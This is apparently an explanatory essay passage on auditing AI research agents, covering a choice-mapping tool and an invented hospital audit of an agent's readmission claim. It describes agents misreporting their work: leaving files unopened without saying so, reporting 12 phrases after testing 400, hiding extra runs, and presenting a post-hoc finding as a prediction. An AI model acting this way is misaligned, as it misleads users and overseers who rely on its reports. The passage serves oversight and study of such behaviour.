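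The reports left out many of the choices made in the code. From the text alone, ForkSCOPE recovered about 64% of the choices in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Even when it had both the code and the text, it found no mention in the text of 7% to 9% of the choices. That share roughly doubled with a different model, and nobody has established which result is correct.

The viewer shows how much each fork affects the results but hides which options raise or lower them. This keeps users from choosing a path because its result is favourable, but an overseer who suspects tuning needs that information. ForkSCOPE also works from final scripts and reports, so it will usually miss any analysis that an agent tried and then deleted.

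The map cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. Repeated builds from identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks, though the common ones were stable. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested ForkSCOPE with users, so nobody knows whether an overseer finds more faults using the map than reading the raw logs. Three of them labelled samples of the choices by hand. Two of them agreed 82% of the time on whether two pieces of code made the same choice, and two builds of the map agreed 85% of the time, so the grouping is about as consistent as human judgement.

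### An audit from start to finish

In an invented example, a hospital network gives a research agent two million discharge letters, one per patient, and asks it to find signs that a patient will need to return. The agent reports that 8.7% of patients whose doctor described them as "pleasant" return within 30 days, compared with 10% of other patients. The word occurs in 10,000 letters, so 870 of these patients returned instead of the expected 1,000. The p-value is 0.000015, or 16 bits, about as strong as the published Genesis result. The hospital's managers want to schedule fewer follow-up visits for these patients.

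Before opening the log, the overseer writes down a decision rule. The claim passes only if it holds in letters the agent has never seen, in a single planned test at the 0.05 level. The overseer then runs the checks in order of effort, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Step | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count the analyses | Two hours | Runs and comparisons outside the log |
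| Find when the agent fixed the hypothesis | Three hours and $100 | Influences the agent never wrote down |
| Vary arbitrary choices | One day, partly a doctor's | Faults that all the versions share |
| Test fresh letters | Two months and a legal agreement | Small effects and other explanations |

#### Count the analyses

The overseer first checks whether the agent opened every file. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. The agent in this case opened every file.

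The agent's report mentions 12 phrases. According to the log, the agent tested 400, each with three follow-up periods and with planned readmissions either included or left out. That makes 2,400 tests, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.036, which is still significant.

However, Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may not detect misuse that leaves no trace in the logs. The overseer therefore asks for the billing records, which neither the agent nor its user can edit. The records show three runs of similar length, and the user submitted one of them. If each run included 2,400 tests, the corrected p-value is 0.11.

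Even this may understate the search. The agent had read 3,000 letters and their outcomes before it proposed any phrases, and nobody can count the comparisons it made while reading.

#### Find when the agent fixed the hypothesis

The agent's report presents the claim as a prediction from the theory that a good relationship with a doctor helps recovery. But in the log, the word "pleasant" first appears in a table of results, and the theory appears only 40 minutes later. The search therefore used all two million letters, and none can serve as held-out data.

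The agent also chose the 30-day period after seeing the results for 30, 60 and 90 days. It wrote that hospitals commonly use 30 days, which is true but may not be why it chose that period. The overseer tests this by restarting the agent from that point 20 times, at $5 each, with the patients' outcomes shuffled. If the agent were following convention, it would choose 30 days almost every time. It chooses 30 days in only eight runs, and in 19 it picks whichever period has the smallest p-value.

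This test gives strong evidence of how the agent usually chooses, but it cannot prove what happened in the original run. It also requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

#### Vary arbitrary choices

A doctor who has not seen the results lists 20 choices that each had an equally good alternative, such as counting 28 days instead of 30. The overseer changes them one at a time, as the critics of the Genesis paper did, and 17 of the changes weaken the result. By the critics' coin-toss reasoning, which is only approximate here, if the choices had not been tuned, 17 or more changes would weaken the result about once in 780 cases. This suggests that the choices were tuned to strengthen the result, but it does not show that the effect is zero.

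The overseer also removes one doctor's letters at a time. An orthopaedic surgeon wrote 1,900 of the 10,000 letters with the word "pleasant", and only 116 of those patients returned. Without this surgeon's letters, the rate of return rises from 8.7% to 9.3%, and the p-value is 0.038 before any correction. As with the four most influential rabbis, this alone proves little. But this surgeon mostly replaces knees, and those patients seldom need to come back, regardless of how the letter describes them.

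#### Test fresh letters

The network's doctors use the word "pleasant" in about 170 new letters a month. At that rate, the overseer would have to wait 19 months for an 80% chance of confirming an effect of the reported size. A neighbouring network has 700,000 letters, 3,500 of them with the word, and agrees to run the test. The overseer registers a plan that compares each patient described as "pleasant" with other patients of the same doctor, so that one surgeon's habits cannot create the effect.

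If the effect is as large as the agent reported, the test has an 84% chance of confirming it. The reported size is probably exaggerated because the search was so wide, and if the true effect is half as large, the chance is 35%.

In the neighbouring network, 341 patients returned, compared with an expected 350 (p = 0.31). The 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. This just excludes the reported fall of 1.3 points but includes a fall half that size.

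#### Decide

The claim fails the rule the overseer wrote down at the start, so the managers keep the follow-up visits. The overseer files the result with the number of tests and the outcome of the fresh test, so nobody later mistakes the original p-value for strong evidence. If nobody had planned to act on the claim, the overseer could have stopped after the second step and labelled it an untested lead.

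Passing alone would not have justified fewer visits either. Doctors may be more likely to call patients pleasant when they are less ill, and that pattern would appear in both networks. The managers would first have needed to compare patients who were equally ill.
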